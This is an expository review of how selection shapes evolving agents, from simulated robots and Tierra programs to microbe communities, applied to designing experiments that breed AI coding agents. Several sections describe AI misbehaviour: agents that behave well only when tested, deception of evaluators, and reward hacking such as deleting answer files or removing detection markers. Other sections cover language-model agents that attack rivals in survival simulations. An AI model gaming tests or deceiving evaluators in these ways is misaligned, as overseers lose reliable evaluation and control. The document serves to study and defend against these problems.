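Experiments with simulated robots have tested adding a ranking to a population that had none. In an algorithm called mEDEA, each robot carries a genome, in this case the weights of the small neural network that steers it. A robot sends mutated copies of its genome to nearby robots and collects theirs. At the end of a fixed lifetime, it replaces its genome with one picked at random from those it collected. Genomes are removed based on age alone, and nobody scores the robots. Genomes that make robots travel still spread, because robots that travel meet more robots to send copies to.

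Haasdijk and colleagues used mEDEA as the control for their own algorithm, MONEE, and ran both with 100 robots in an arena with 150 green and 150 red pucks. A robot lived for about 2,000 time steps and then stood still for 200 as an "egg", which received genomes from passing robots. Under MONEE, each genome arrived with a count of the pucks its robot had collected. The egg ranked the genomes by these counts and picked one, with higher-ranked genomes more likely to be picked. Robots still retired by age, so the ranking affected only which robots became parents. A design can therefore apply scores when choosing parents even if its removal step ignores them.

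Over 64 runs of a million steps each, the MONEE robots learned to collect pucks. The number they collected began to rise after about 100,000 steps and was still rising at the end. The mEDEA robots collected far fewer, and only by running over them on their way to other robots. The task did not make the robots worse at spreading their genomes. In both versions, eggs received about 40 genomes per 1,000 steps once the populations had settled.

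The robots reported their own counts. This was safe only because their heritable code consisted of 54 network weights, which could not alter the counter. Coding agents that report their own scores might learn to inflate them.

When there are several tasks, the ranking also has to weigh them against each other. MONEE gives more credit for whichever colour is scarcer among the counts an egg receives. This made little difference at first. But when Haasdijk and colleagues slowed down robots that collected both colours, most populations without the weighting ended up collecting almost nothing but one colour. With the weighting, they collected both in roughly equal amounts, although it failed once the pressure to specialise became very strong. A team that ranks coding agents by total bugs fixed could likewise end up with agents that can no longer fix a harder kind of bug.

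### When the task shortens a robot's life

In those experiments the task and the surroundings rewarded much the same behaviour, since a robot that travels finds both pucks and eggs. In the coding-agent example, score and copying conflict. Haasdijk (2015) created such a conflict in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics* by making the pucks poisonous. Each puck a robot picked up cut its remaining life by a fixed percentage, which left it less time to spread its genome. The percentage was between 0 and 50%, depending on the experiment. At 10%, a robot with 1,000 steps left would have 810 after two pucks.

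The robots evolved to avoid the poison when eggs selected genomes at random, but kept collecting pucks when eggs selected genomes through tournaments of two based on puck counts. At poison levels up to 20%, these robots collected pucks about as fast per step of active life as when the pucks were harmless. At 50% the rate dropped, but they still collected many more than robots without the task did.

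Haasdijk explains this by measuring how strongly each behaviour correlated with the number of offspring. In the runs without a task, the correlation between distance travelled and offspring was about 0.1. In the runs with the task, the correlation between pucks collected and offspring was clearly higher, except at the 50% level, where it was only slightly higher. Even that small difference was enough to keep the robots collecting. This agrees with the threshold calculation, in which the stronger of two opposing pressures wins, and shows that a tournament of two can be strong enough even when the task hinders the robots that do it. It may not be strong enough for coding agents, whose copying rates could differ by much more.

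### Stronger and weaker rankings compared

Fernández Pérez, Boumaza and Charpillet (2014), in *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics*, varied the strength of the ranking directly. They gave 50 simulated robots a modified version of mEDEA with four ways of picking the next genome from those a robot had received:

- always the best;
- by rank, so that with four genomes the chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%;
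- the better of two drawn at random;
- at random.

Each method ran 30 times, for about 250 generations, on a navigation task and a foraging task. Stronger rankings gave better results on both. On foraging, always picking the best came out ahead on all four measures. The tournament of two beat random choice on two of them, performance at the end of the run and at a fixed point late in the run. On the other two, reaching a target score and staying above it, the difference was not statistically significant. Few runs of either method reached the target, so this is weak evidence that the two were equal. A team could therefore add a tournament and still miss its target in most runs.

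The robots that picked genomes at random also collected more food as the runs went on. They had evolved to move around and meet other robots, and collected food on the way. Fernández Pérez and colleagues watched them in the simulator and saw that they were not attracted to food. A rising average score is therefore poor evidence that the ranking determines which genomes are reproduced.

Fernández Pérez and colleagues note that ordinary evolutionary algorithms usually avoid copying only the single best agent, because the population can settle too early on a mediocre solution. They suggest that it worked for their robots because each one chose only among the genomes it had received, so different robots kept different lines going. In a central outer loop, one agent with a lucky score could fill every place. Suppose the loop tests each of the 110 coding agents on 10 tasks and fills all 100 places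 with copies of the top scorer. There is about a one in five chance that the top scorer is a B agent, which would eliminate A after one round.

### When groups are ranked but members multiply

In some experiments, the outer loop ranks groups of agents rather than individuals, because the result depends on how the members work together. Members may still multiply within each group by their own rules.

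Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019) simulated this with microbes in *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*. In each community, a helper species digested waste and released a by-product, which a manufacturer species used to grow and to make a valuable product, such as a drug. Manufacturer cells that put more of their growth into the product divided more slowly, so cells that made little or none spread within every community. The experimenter grew 100 communities from about 100 cells each through roughly six doublings, measured the product, and split the chosen communities into 100 new ones.

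| How the experimenter chose and split communities | Product over many cycles |
|---|---|
| At random | Fell to zero |
| All 100, one new community from each | Fell to zero |
| Best 2, 50 new communities from each | Did not improve |
| Best one first, then the next, until there were 100 | Barely improved |
| Best 10, 10 new communities from each | Improved somewhat |
| Best one first, with a fixed amount of each species in every new community | Came close to the maximum |

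Choosing only the very best communities failed because luck often determined which ones did best. The simulated experimenter split communities with a pipette, which might deliver 70 to 130 cells when the target was 100. A community that happened to start with more cells, or with more helpers, made more product whatever its manufacturers were like. The winner often could not pass on its advantage, yet its offspring filled 60 to 70 of the next 100 places. Spreading the places over the best 10 gave unlucky communities with good cells a chance. Fixing the starting amounts worked better still, because it removed most of the luck. Letting communities grow until they had nearly used up their food also helped, since unlucky ones could catch up.

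If the new communities are large, or grow for many doublings between rankings, non-producers take over in all of them. The communities then become alike, leaving no differences to rank them by.

Real experiments have had mixed results. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, a meta-analysis of 13 experiments, found a positive effect in 8, but the average effect was not significantly different from zero. With so few experiments, it could have missed a real effect, and some studies in the field lacked proper controls. Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, also describe past success as modest. In their simulations, they had communities of known species compete and regularly reshuffled the species between them.

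### Ranking teams of agents

These findings come from microbes, so applying them to AI agents is an inference, but the mechanism requires only that members of a group copy themselves at different rates. Suppose the experimenter divides the 100 coding agents into ten teams of ten and ranks the teams by the share of tasks they solve. Inside each team, the agents copy themselves at their own rates and the outer loop removes the surplus at random. A team that starts with one B agent will be about 22% B after 5 rounds, 41% after 10 and 91% after 25. The share of tasks it solves falls only from 59% to 56% in the first 10 rounds, so a short test could easily miss the change.

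Ranking teams can still work if some of them have no B agents. When B makes up 10% of the population and the experimenter forms teams at random, about 35% of ten-member teams will consist only of A agents, compared with about 0.5% of 50-member teams. The experimenter therefore has more all-A teams to select from when teams are small, although mutation can produce new fast copiers in any team.

It is safest for the outer loop to do all the copying, both within teams and between them, because this removes B's advantage. The outer loop can also copy a winning team member by member, so that every new team starts with the same composition. Microbiologists would need a cell-sorting machine to come close to this. Luck still affects the test results, so it is better to copy several of the top teams than to fill every place with copies of one.

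Ranking individuals and building teams from the winners may not avoid the problem, because the individuals that do best alone may not make the best team. Xie and colleagues bred manufacturers on their own, with the by-product supplied. The most productive manufacturers in that setting put 13% of their growth into the product, while the best communities needed manufacturers that put in 41%. Similarly, a coding agent that spends its time reviewing its teammates' repairs may raise the team's score considerably, but it completes few tasks itself and would be among the first removed if the outer loop ranked agents individually.

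## Keeping candidates from influencing the test that ranks them

A ranking gives the experimenter control only if candidates cannot raise their scores except by doing the task better. If they can recognise the test, alter it or mislead the people who mark it, the outer loop still removes the lowest scorers, but it no longer favours the trait the experimenter wants.

### Organisms that played dead

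*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from Avida, a world of self-copying programs like Tierra. Programs that perform certain tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. To study how the programs coped with harmful mutations, Charles Ofria wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

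Copying rates held steady at first, then rose again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they seemed harmless during the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Requiring organisms to pass ten tests would let through only about one in 1,000 of these, but an organism that skipped the task a tenth of the time would still pass all ten about 35% of the time, though it would gain less speed. Ofria eventually stopped relying on the separate test and instead tracked copying rates along each lineage,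 removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors as the experiment ran.

Avida organisms can't plan or understand what a test is. Mutation and selection alone produced the behaviour, because the test decided which organisms survived and could be detected from its inputs.

### A coding agent that behaves well only under test

Suppose one of the 100 coding agents acquires a heritable change that makes it work differently when it is being tested. This type, D, solves 60% of its tasks under test, as A does. On ordinary work it hurries, so it solves only 50% and makes 1.2 copies a round, as B does. The agents copy at their own rates, and survival is proportional to the squared score, a rule that selected strongly enough to make B shrink.

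| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of D | Tasks solved in tests | Tasks solved in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 78% | 12% | 10% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| 20 | 56% | 1% | 43% | 59.9% | 55.6% |
| 30 | 17% | under 0.1% | 83% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
| 40 | 3% | under 0.1% | 97% | 60.0% | 50.3% |

The ranking removes B, but A and D have the same score, so D's copies are as likely to stay as A's. The ratio of D to A therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, as it would under random removal, and a stronger ranking would not change this. An experimenter who looked only at test results would see steady improvement and then a plateau, while ordinary work got worse from about round 10.

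A copying gate that limited each agent to one copy a round would remove D's advantage. It would not help against agents that inflate their scores, because the outer loop itself would give them extra copies.

### When agents design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) analyses a situation in which people control copying but AI systems design their own descendants. People set each system's fitness, which is the computing resources they give to its descendants. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so Harris represents the possible systems as an infinite branching tree in which no line returns to an earlier design. A system with fitness f that designs a particular successor with probability Q contributes f × Q copies of that successor to the next generation.

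A system that does well now may design poor successors. Harris therefore measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a system's descendants multiply per generation. If Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows, where that limit exists. The exponent equals the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness within the lineage.

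Suppose one lineage's average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5, while another's stays at 1.1. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.25, but it returns to its original size every two generations, so its exponent is 1. The second has an exponent of 1.1 and is 6.7 times its original size after 20 generations. The first lineage's share of the population therefore shrinks towards zero.

Rewarding fitter systems doesn't guarantee that average fitness will rise. In biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem says that without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its mean. If the outer loop starts with equal numbers of two systems that score 0.5 and 0.6, and copies them in proportion to their scores, average fitness rises by 0.0025/0.55, or about half a percentage point, in the first round. Self-designed systems change too much between generations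 for the theorem to apply. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each system designs only one successor, which is worse than its predecessor, so people have nothing to choose between and fitness can fall to zero.

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if reachable fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of itself. When a lineage reaches a high fitness, locked copies preserve that fitness and outgrow everything less fit. A weaker condition, that each system has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself, gives only a lower bound on long-run growth. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share of the population can repeatedly have low or even zero fitness despite the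 locking.

A percentage score already has an upper limit, unlike a count of bugs fixed. An outer loop could approximate locking by reserving some places for agents that it copies exactly and lets no one alter. But locking preserves whatever earns high fitness, including successful cheating.

### Why deception can spread under human control

Harris models cheating by treating fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Given locking and limited fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable values.

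Suppose people score the coding agents' repairs, and a misleading summary can add 15 points. An agent that would earn 60 points honestly will get 75 with such a summary, beating both an equally capable honest agent and a better one that earns 70. In the long run, the population will consist of agents that are as capable and as deceptive as possible. Although people decide how many copies each agent gets, a trait that none of them wanted spreads because it influences their decisions.

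The independence assumption matters because if misleading summaries took time away from repairs, selection might favour honesty when deception earned few points. Harris also leaves out how AI systems communicate with each other and adapt to what people do, either of which could make deception more or less effective.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) provides some experimental support. In the study, six language-model agents revised their own strategies while competing for bids in 50 scenarios. When their revisions were unconstrained, the agents drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could still succeed. One agent that had been too weak to win any bids began winning them once its strategies became deceptive, though its abilities had not changed. A false promise can directly help an agent win a bid, so the drift might be weaker if the test ran the agents' code instead of relying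 on their claims.

### What objective tests can and cannot prevent

Harris recommends basing reproduction on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgement. An agent gains nothing from charming a reviewer if a program counts the solved tasks. He accepts that agents may still exploit flaws in the program, but argues that selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

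This advice is sound where a program can measure what the experimenter wants, but it solves only part of the problem. Removing the human judge removes the reward for misleading people, but candidates can still gain by recognising the test. Ofria's test was fully automatic, and the organisms still evolved to hide their behaviour from it.

Automatic tests also have loopholes. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving changes to it. In one experiment, candidates scored well if their output matched the answers in a set of text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score, which made ranking them no better than removing them at random. When another team limited how much processor time candidates could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

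Candidates written by language models can exploit subtler loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is a frequent problem in experiments with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to evolve programs. Reward hacking means raising the score without getting closer to the goal. One user described a program that created a new type of list and redefined its length. An AI critic that reviewed experiments in advance caught many common loopholes, but reward hacks still often appeared during the runs.

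A missing check can spoil results even when the goal is simple. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes evolving programs that choose which entries to keep in a language model's working memory. The evaluator did not check that the number of entries matched the memory budget, and some evolved programs exploited the omission. The researchers added the check, corrected the affected programs and reran them. In another run, they discarded a program from iteration 1,264 as a reward hack and reported one from iteration 1,073 instead.

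### More search towards the wrong target

A team might hope that a larger search would eventually get past a flawed test. Lo and Zhao's model gives a reason to doubt this. Individuals in the model choose between two actions, and the first succeeds with probability p. A lineage grows fastest when the fraction f of its members that choose the first action equals p. Any other fraction costs it growth, and Lo and Zhao call the loss per generation its growth regret:

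p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In each generation, an agent creates several variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap to a target. The agent keeps the closest variant, then closes a fixed share of the remaining gap by learning. Lo and Zhao simulated a change in p from 0.4 to 0.6 with the correct target. Growth regret fell to 1% of its initial value after about 22 generations with learning alone, 6.2 with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

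If the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of the correct 0.6, the agent approaches 0.55 at the same long-run rate as it would have approached 0.6, and extra variants speed it up just as much. The regret the evaluator measures disappears, but the true regret settles at about 0.005, which means the lineage grows about 0.5% more slowly each generation than it could.

The population in the model recovers because Lo and Zhao assume that a second lineage already has the right behaviour. Natural selection acts on actual success, whatever the evaluator reports, so this lineage slowly takes over. In the long run, the population's regret halves about every 68 generations with a target of 0.55, but would halve about every 17 with a worse target of 0.5, because the second lineage would have a larger advantage. A smaller error in the test therefore takes longer to correct this way.

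An agent experiment can't rely on natural selection to make the correction. In Lo and Zhao's model, success in the environment means leaving more descendants, so natural selection favours the right behaviour by definition. But among the coding agents, it would favour B or D. Lo and Zhao call for independent evaluation. They cite an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up tool use.

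### The dispute over breeding capable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise two objections to breeding AI that apply even if people control every copy. They argue that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures, and that selecting for cognitive ability may weaken human control. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the testing problem worse.

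The first objection is strong when a single failure could do great harm. To be 95% confident that an agent fails dangerously in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, an experimenter needs about 3,000 test tasks without such a failure. For a limit of one in a million, the experimenter needs about 3 million. Both figures assume the agent behaves the same way outside the test. Boudry's comparison with dog breeders doesn't help here, because breeders never needed such low failure rates. A search aimed at failures may find them sooner than random testing, and *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) suggests using evolution to generate varied test scenarios.

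Researchers can examine what happens inside a model as well as how it behaves, so Müller and colleagues go too far in calling purely behavioural evaluation inevitable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in every model. The classifiers were far from perfect, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved under test as it did with real users. These methods, which dog breeders lacked, still need much more proof in systems that evolve over many rounds.

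Boudry's example on cognitive ability is chess programs, which stayed controllable as they improved. He argues more broadly that a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, and that someone would have to program it or blind selection would have to produce it over thousands of generations. But a candidate can undermine a ranking without any desire for dominance, as the Avida organisms did.

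Selecting for wins at a board game can also do harm. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class competition in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entrant's program had evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The rules allowed this, so selection for winning favoured disabling the opponent.

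The evidence on whether more capable models are harder to test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research in which the ability to recognise tests grew with model size, but also a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same. Recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities, which supports Boudry's view that capability alone doesn't make a system evasive. However, an evolutionary experiment with a recognisable test rewards any variant that recognises it and changes its behaviour to score better.

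Boudry also argues from commercial pressure that companies, regulators and customers want obedient, helpful systems, and that laboratories retrain models that seem deceptive. Müller and colleagues object that later users may select for other traits, such as holding people's attention or getting past filters. Boudry answers that those users are still breeders, even if their intentions are bad, and that breeders with varied tastes make it less likely that every system will become selfish.

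These pressures are a good reason to expect developers to want docile agents, but that doesn't mean developers can measure docility. Customers never see most of the agents in an experiment, and laboratories can retrain only against deception that they notice. Boudry says that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone, but an agent's spread does depend on this in an experiment that copies agents by score. He also says that a truly Darwinian case would need heritable deception that lets agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, and a test that agents can game may provide those conditions.

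For someone designing an experiment, Müller and colleagues are therefore right to distrust the tests, even if Boudry is right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to escape. The experimenter has to select for controllability as well as ability, and measure both in ways the agents can't influence.

### Making the test harder to game

Varying the test removes the simplest clues that let candidates score well without learning the task. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks meant to learn which objects were edible. The researchers always alternated food and poison, so the networks evolved to eat every other object, whatever it was. Randomising the order solved the problem. The equivalent for coding agents is to draw new tasks each round and vary their order, format and file names.

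New tasks also need to look like ordinary work. Suppose D behaves as it does in ordinary work whenever it fails to recognise a test task. Under survival in proportion to the squared score, the result depends on how many of the test tasks it fails to recognise:

| Test tasks that D fails to recognise | D's test score | Change in the ratio of D to A each round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | × 1.20 |
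| 25% | 57.5% | × 1.10 |
| 50% | 55% | × 1.01 |
| 75% | 52.5% | × 0.92 |
| All | 50% | × 0.83 |

D stops gaining on A once it mistakes about 52% of the test tasks for ordinary work. If the outer loop raised the scores to the fourth power instead, mistaking about 27% would be enough, so a stronger ranking helps once the test is partly hidden. The surest way to hide a test is to let agents finish their ordinary work and only then pick a random sample to score. Scoring this sample takes more work, because ordinary tasks don't come with known answers.

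Hidden tests should not be the only check for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems they could easily cheat on by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into their programs. A language model judge detected cheating very well in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a judge of this kind in Vesper, a system for discovering algorithms. A separate agent inspects the code of each candidate that passes the test, and Vesper bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. The judge doesn't have to catch every cheat. D makes 1.2 copies for each of A's, so barring more than one in six D agents each round would stop D gaining on A, provided the judge didn't bar A agents too. But selection would then favour any variant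 of D whose code the judge was less likely to suspect.

The scoring code and correct answers should be stored where no candidate can change them, and each candidate should run in a fresh environment so that one candidate's damage can't alter another's score. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a system in which language models may edit any part of a program that trains another model. When the evaluation starts, the system overrides their edits to the training data, the validation data and the formula for measuring error. This also blocks some legitimate improvements to the formula, which the researchers accept in order to prevent trivial cheats. Limiting how much models can edit also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when models could rewrite whole files than when they could make only limited edits.

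Finally, the experimenter can compare each lineage's results inside and outside the test. With 100 tasks of each kind, an honest A agent would show a gap of 10 points or more by chance about 15% of the time, so a single agent's gap is weak evidence. Pooling results from four agents of the same lineage reduces that to under 1%. Ordinary tasks may be harder than test tasks, so it is best to look for lineages whose gap is unusually large compared with the others. A lineage that does worse inside the test also deserves attention. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse under test if it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

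## Deciding how agents get computing time and other scarce resources

In a population capped at 100 agents, any agent that gains a place takes it from another, even if the outer loop makes every copy. An experimenter who sets a cap therefore can't avoid competition, but can decide whether agents are able to enlarge their own share of scarce resources. Computing time usually matters most, because an agent with more of it can attempt more tasks, but the same decision arises for memory, money to pay for model calls, and places in the population.

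### Four ways to share out computing time

- Under a quota, every agent gets the same fixed amount, say one hour a round, whatever it does.
- Under score-based shares, the outer loop gives more time to agents that did better in the previous round.
- In a shared pool, agents draw time from a common stock until it runs out, so those that draw fastest get most.
- In an open market, agents earn the money for their computing from people or programs outside the experiment.

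To compare quotas with a pool, suppose that all 100 coding agents are type A and that the outer loop copies them in proportion to the number of tasks they complete. One agent then acquires a heritable change that makes it flood the scheduler with requests. This type, E, gives up 10% of its task work to send them, but in a shared pool it gets 20% more computing time than its rivals.

Under quotas, the requests have no effect. E completes 0.9 tasks for each one a rival completes, so it leaves 0.9 offspring for each of the rival's. In the pool, both figures rise to 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08.

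| Round | Share of E under quotas | Share of E in the pool | Tasks completed in the pool, compared with all type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 99.5% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 18% | 97.9% |
| 60 | under 0.1% | 51% | 94.5% |
| 80 | under 0.1% | 83% | 91.5% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 96% | 90.4% |

The pool of computing time doesn't grow, so once every agent floods the scheduler, each gets the same hour it had at the start and does 10% less work with it. A second change that cut work per hour by another 10% to gain 20% more time would spread in the same way. After five such changes, the population would complete only 59% of its original work, even though the outer loop would still make every copy and count every task correctly.

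A type that gives up a fraction w of its work to gain a fraction g more time spreads whenever (1 − w)(1 + g) is greater than 1. For 20% more time, it can give up almost a sixth of its work and still spread. A quota prevents this by making g zero, though it may leave some time unused. Another remedy is to score agents on tasks completed per hour used. E then scores 0.9 even in the pool, provided the outer loop measures the hours itself. But an agent can raise this score by attempting only the quickest tasks.

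Allocating computing time by score keeps the decision with the experimenter, but it can prolong an advantage that began as luck. Suppose two equally able agents complete 12 and 10 tasks in the first round. If each agent gets time in proportion to the number of tasks it completed, the lucky agent gets 20% more time in the next round and will, on average, complete 20% more tasks again. Allocating time by success rate avoids this, because extra hours don't raise the share of tasks an agent solves. Under either method, an agent that has learned to game the test gains computing time as well as copies.

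### Tierra's programs and their parasites

The ecologist Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, wanted natural selection because he thought artificial selection could never be as creative. He started Tierra with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program finds the markers at its two ends, calculates its length, reserves that much memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. It then releases the copy as a separate program. Making the first copy takes 839 steps of processor time.

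Each program could write only in its own block of memory and the one it had reserved, but it could read and run any other program's code. A routine called the slicer gave each program in turn a small slice of processor time, and every new program received slices too. When memory was 80% full, another routine, the reaper, began to remove programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom and moved up when their instructions caused errors, so the reaper tended to remove old and faulty programs. Programs varied because their stored instructions changed at random and copying introduced errors.

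After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs had filled the available memory. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. In one case, a single-bit change made a marker in the middle of the ancestor look like the end marker. The program then calculated its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions, which left out the copying routine. These short programs could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine. They didn't damage their hosts directly, but they competed with them for memory and had an advantage because short programs take less time to copy. When hosts became scarce, the parasites could no longer find a copying routine. Their failed calls counted as errors, the reaper removed them, and the hosts recovered.

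Other programs then evolved in response:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Ran its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Ran its own routine, and the 45-instruction parasite died out beside it |
| New parasite | 51 | Got round the resistance of the 79-instruction host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Ran its own routine and captured the processor time of parasites that used it |
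| Social program | 61 | Could copy itself only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social programs and captured control as it passed from one to the other |

When a parasite called the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's time slices went into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which the social programs evolved. These programs were 24% shorter than the ancestor and depended on their neighbours to pass control back to them, a dependence the cheaters exploited. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the whole sequence took about a billion steps.

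### How an equal share can fail to be a quota

Tierra's slicer divided processor time fairly evenly among programs, but Ray found that much of the evolution consisted of programs finding ways to exploit one another. Equal slices did not prevent this, because hyper-parasites could use slices that belonged to parasites. A quota for coding agents therefore has to control who uses the time as well as how much each agent receives. If an agent can place jobs in another's queue, or get another agent to run its code, it can get more than its share of time even though the records still show one hour for each agent.

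Equal slices also failed to limit lineages, because every newborn received its own slice and a lineage that doubled its numbers doubled its processor time. One program that Ray examined after a run of 15 billion steps had even evolved a way to double its own share. Coding agents could multiply their time in the same way if every temporary helper got its own hour, since an agent with five helpers would control six hours. The outer loop should count helpers' time against the agent that started them.

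The formula for dividing computing time also selects among candidates, whether or not the experimenter intends it to. When every program got slices of the same size, Tierra favoured short programs, because they needed fewer slices to finish a copy. Making slices proportional to a program's length removed this advantage, and making them grow faster than length favoured long programs. Programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions in one run that favoured length, while the smallest programs in runs that favoured shortness had 22 instructions and copied themselves in 146 steps. Like Spiegelman's RNA, these small programs kept little beyond what copying required. For coding agents, an equal number of hours favours fast models and an equal number of generated words favours concise ones, so experimenters should choose the unit carefully.

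Ray accepted that his programs did no useful work. He proposed inserting application code into them and giving them processor time according to how well and how efficiently that code ran, which he called artificial selection. This score-based share would give more time to the programs that ran the code best, but a hyper-parasite might still take it from them, so the system would also need to protect each program's time.

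Parasites also helped preserve variety, which an experimenter might want. Ray began with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million steps only 8 lengths remained. When he repeated the trial with a parasite, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. This is a single comparison, and reserving places for different types is a safer way to preserve variety.

### Language-model agents that can share or attack

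Unlike Tierra's programs, language-model agents start with many habits learned in training. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put such agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, an older simulation. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and it gained 50 when it found a food source. It died when its energy ran out. It could also give energy to nearby agents or kill them and take theirs. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal.

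When food was plentiful and agents could not share or attack, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps and few agents died. Most agents reproduced soon after saving the necessary 150 units. Masumori and Ikegami used only GPT-4o-mini for this test because the growing population made larger models too expensive. They then restored sharing and attacking and capped the population at 60. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, and GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce but shared little.

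The highest attack rates come from separate trials that used two agents instead of a population. The two stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack when the prompt called it a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
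| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini neither attacked nor shared under the ordinary prompt. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. They also read the results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but this evidence is thin because one added sentence cut GPT-4o's attack rate by four fifths. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per model.

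These experiments don't show selection either, because Masumori and Ikegami describe no heritable difference between the agents in a population. Offspring ran the same model with the same instructions, so an agent that attacked had no attacking trait to pass on. The differences in the table are between models, and they would become heritable if an experimenter mixed several models in one population and let each copy keep its parent's model. GPT-4o agents might then become more common when food ran short, and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents might become less common because they gave energy away. The outcome would also depend on how the victims' neighbours responded.

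### When cooperative types outlast selfish ones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, did give agents a heritable difference. They simulated a band of hunter-gatherers with GPT-5-mini and started each run with eight agents, two of each moral type:

- Universal agents cared about everyone.
- Reciprocal agents cared about those who cared about others in return.
- Kin-focused agents cared about their family.
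- Selfish agents cared about themselves. They reproduced but gave their offspring no further help.

Offspring inherited their parent's type without mutation. Agents could gather plants safely, hunt animals for more food at some risk, share food, rob and fight. All four types aimed to survive and reproduce. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

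| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden from other agents | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

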